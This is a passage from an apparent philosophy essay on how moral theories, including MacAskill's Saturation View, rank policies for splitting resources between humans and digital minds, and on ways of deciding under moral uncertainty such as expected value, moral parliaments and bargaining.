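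The choice of groups is a bigger difficulty. If every individual is a separate group, the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes the total view. Dividing people into groups also seems to create value out of nothing. A population with a total welfare of 1,000 has a value of about 32. If slight oppression of its bald members splits it into two groups, with 500 and 499 units, the value rises to about 45.

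Hong avoids this result by holding that worlds with different groups cannot be compared. The view therefore implies nothing about whether to create digital minds, and it can rank A, B and C only once those minds exist.

### Valuing variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, starts from a problem with copying. In a world of very different people who all live excellent lives, raising everyone to the level of the happiest would surely be an improvement. If everyone were instead replaced with identical copies of that happiest person, the number of lives and their welfare would be the same as in the improved world, so a theory that looks only at welfare levels has to rate the two equally. Such a theory therefore implies that the world of copies is better than the original, varied world.

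MacAskill finds this hard to accept. He notes that someone with an enormously long life would probably not choose to relive a single best moment forever, even if she could never get bored. He argues that if variety matters within a life, it should matter at least somewhat across lives.

The Saturation View arranges every possible kind of experience as a point in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. Each happy experience lights up its own point and a small area around it, in proportion to its welfare. Extra light adds less and less brightness, up to a maximum. The value of a world is the total brightness of the landscape, minus a similar total for suffering. In a simplified version with nine regions, a region that receives an amount of light x has a brightness of x/(x + 1). Endless copies of one experience can light up at most six regions, so their value stays below 6, while the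 value of a varied world can approach 9.

Forethought does not score the three policies, but they can be scored with the same formula. Suppose human-like experiences fill 1% of the landscape, there are a million units of resources, and each part of the landscape gets as much light as there are units devoted to it. Humans get 100 units under C, which brings their part to 99% of full brightness. C then scores 99.99% of the maximum, B scores 99% and A scores about 1%. C scores highest because it includes kinds of experience that B leaves out. MacAskill makes a related point about A in a reply to comments on *The Saturation View*. He says that a future of diverse but entirely human-derived lives, with no AI or alien forms of life, might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

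The result depends on resources being plentiful. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies of one kind of experience to reach half its maximum value. Until then the view behaves almost like total utilitarianism, and B comes out slightly ahead. The view values human-like experiences rather than human bodies, so uploads who lived ordinary human lives could contribute the same kinds of experience. Whether digital minds exist yet matters less under this view. But if there were already so many near-identical ones that further resources for them would add little value, humans would have a stronger claim.

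Critics reply that variety benefits no one. *The Reified Referent*, a forum essay, describes two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In the first world, one gets a foot massage and the other gets a meal. In the second, both get the meal. All these pleasures are equally good. On the Saturation View, the first world is better, although neither person is better off in it. MacAskill answers that this objection would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond people's enjoyment of them.

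He regards suffering as the hardest problem for his view. If each addition of suffering also matters less than the last, then once a world contains enough of it, adding a vast amount more of the same kind makes the world almost no worse, and one barely happy life could make up for it. This is especially worrying for digital minds, because anyone who could easily copy a suffering mind would produce the kind of suffering that the view discounts.

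### The verdicts side by side

| View | Digital minds still to be created | Digital minds already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | B and C almost equal; A wins if humans would live better than digital minds | B best, C about 99.99% |
| Critical level | B best and C about 99.99% if digital lives are above the level; otherwise A best | B best, C about 99.99% |
| Strict person-affecting | A best; C up to about 90%, B zero | C about 99.99% if the minds are very numerous; C beats B if they are few |
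| Asymmetric person-affecting | A best if even a few digital lives are bad, unless good lives can offset them | As for the strict view |
| Priority to the worse off | B best, C about 99.99% | B best, C at least 99.99% |
| Equality | A and B both equal; C depends on how we measure gaps | A and B very unequal; C depends on numbers and measure |
| Sufficiency | A and C pass if the economy is large enough; B only if humanity fades out gently | Only C can pass |
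| Group prioritarianism | No verdict | C close to ideal with square roots, far from it with logarithms |
| Saturation View | C best if resources are vast and digital lives are varied | The same, with a larger human share if existing minds already light up their part of the landscape almost fully |

C is much easier to approve if the digital minds already exist, because A would then let them die. But the number of theories that approve C overstates its support, because many of them share the same reason. Total, average, critical-level and prioritarian views approve it because losing 0.01% of resources makes little difference by their standards, and they would approve a human share of 0.001% just as readily. The person-affecting views that approve C all rely on the premise that humans benefit less and less from additional resources. If that premise is wrong, none of them would support C.

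### Choosing when unsure

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right needs a way to choose between options. The most popular proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain. She would weight the score each theory gives an option by her credence in that theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be right, and pick the option with the highest expected score. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) examines this proposal at length.

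Suppose her credence is p in the total view and 1 − p in a human-centred view. The total view scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 0.9999, and the human-centred view scores them at 1, 0 and 0.9. The expected scores are

A: 1 − p

B: p

C: 0.9999p + 0.9(1 − p)

C beats A when p is above about 9%, and it beats B when p is below about 99.99%. So nearly anyone who takes both views seriously should choose C.

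The lower limit on p depends on the human-centred score of 0.9. If extra consumption is valued at η = 1 and the economy grows a trillionfold, that score is 0.67, and p must be above about 25%. If the economy grows a millionfold, the score is 0.33, and p must be above about 40%. The upper limit stays near 99.99% in both cases.

This comparison includes only three policies, though, and nothing requires her to choose among those. If the human score follows the η = 1 curve in a trillionfold economy, the expected score is greatest when the human share is

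s = (1 − p) / (27.6p)

where 27.6 is the natural logarithm of a trillion. At p = 50%, the best share is about 3.6%. At p = 90% it is about 0.4%. It falls to 0.01% only when she is about 99.7% sure of the total view. So the method that makes C look so attractive next to A and B recommends a considerably larger human share when intermediate options are available.

### When one theory swamps the rest

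In this calculation, each theory's best policy scores 1 and its worst scores 0. A total utilitarian may object that this hides how much is at stake. On her view the choice affects 2 × 10^19 lives, compared with ten billion on the human-centred view. If each life counts equally on both theories, her scores should be multiplied by two billion.

This change reverses the result. B now has the highest expected score unless the credence in the total view is below about one in 220,000. By this method, someone who was 99.999% sure that only humans mattered should still let humanity die out. Greaves and Ord reach a more general result in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They find that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value leads people towards the choices of the total and critical-level views, even if they find those views unlikely.

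Shulman and Bostrom also think that, depending on how a person handles her uncertainty, she may conclude that she should devote everything to super-beneficiaries or that she should set aside at least some resources for existing humans. They find the second conclusion more plausible.

One approach is to keep the theories' scales equal. MacAskill and his co-authors discuss variance voting, which rescales each theory so that its scores are equally spread out. Applied to the three policies, it moves the lower limit for C from 9.1% to about 9.5%. But the spread depends on which options are on the list, so adding a policy that nobody wants could change the result. Critics also doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing share any scale at all. If they are right, setting the scales equal is a choice to give each theory a similar say, and it doesn't show how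 much is at stake.

### Votes, bargains and proportional shares

A moral parliament gives each theory delegates in proportion to the credence in it, instead of adding up scores. If the delegates simply vote, those with more than half the seats get A or B, whichever they prefer. If the parliament instead picks the winning theory by a lottery weighted by seats, even a small minority has some chance of winning, which gives it something to bargain with. The two sides are then like groups fighting for control, and both prefer C whenever p is between 10% and 99.99%.

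In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from the simpler intuition that if a donor is torn between two charities because she is unsure which of two moral theories is right, she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They note that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions, appear to follow something like this rule.

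When applied to digital minds, the rule gives humans far more than C does. At equal credences, humans get half of everything, which would score about 0.97 on the human-centred view (using the η = 1 curve) but only 0.5 on the total view. At 90% credence in the total view, humans get a tenth. Their share falls to 0.01% only when that credence reaches 99.99%.

Splitting can also backfire. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine ten giraffes in one flooding mine shaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer unsure which of two theories of animals' moral status is right could block either shaft and save the animals in it, or do nothing, in which case some of each would survive. If she divides her materials and partly blocks both shafts, all the animals die, which is the worst result under both theories.

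Their remedy is to let representatives of the theories trade. Each representative gets resources in proportion to the credence in its theory and may make any deal that leaves both sides better off. They choose among possible deals using the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For example, if a donor torn between a fertility charity and a contraception charity split her money between them, her gifts would cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above that result, so the deal sends all her money to the nets.

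Bargaining is also immune to swamping. Suppose that without an agreement, both the total view and the human-centred view would score zero. The product of their scores is then zero for A and B, since each gives one side nothing, and about 0.9 (0.9999 × 0.9) for C. Multiplying the total view's scores by two billion multiplies every product by two billion, so C still wins. If the two sides may choose any share, humans get about 4% under the η = 1 curve in a trillionfold economy.

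But under the rule that Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, the two sides split the resources in proportion to credence if they fail to agree, rather than both getting nothing. With equal credences, humans start with half, so any deal that only moves resources to digital minds makes them worse off. The total view's side would have to offer something else, such as security. Suppose humans had a 10% risk of losing their whole half, and an agreement would remove that risk. On the same curve, a secure 4% would be slightly better for them than the insecure half. A secure 0.01% would be better only if the risk were above about 32%.
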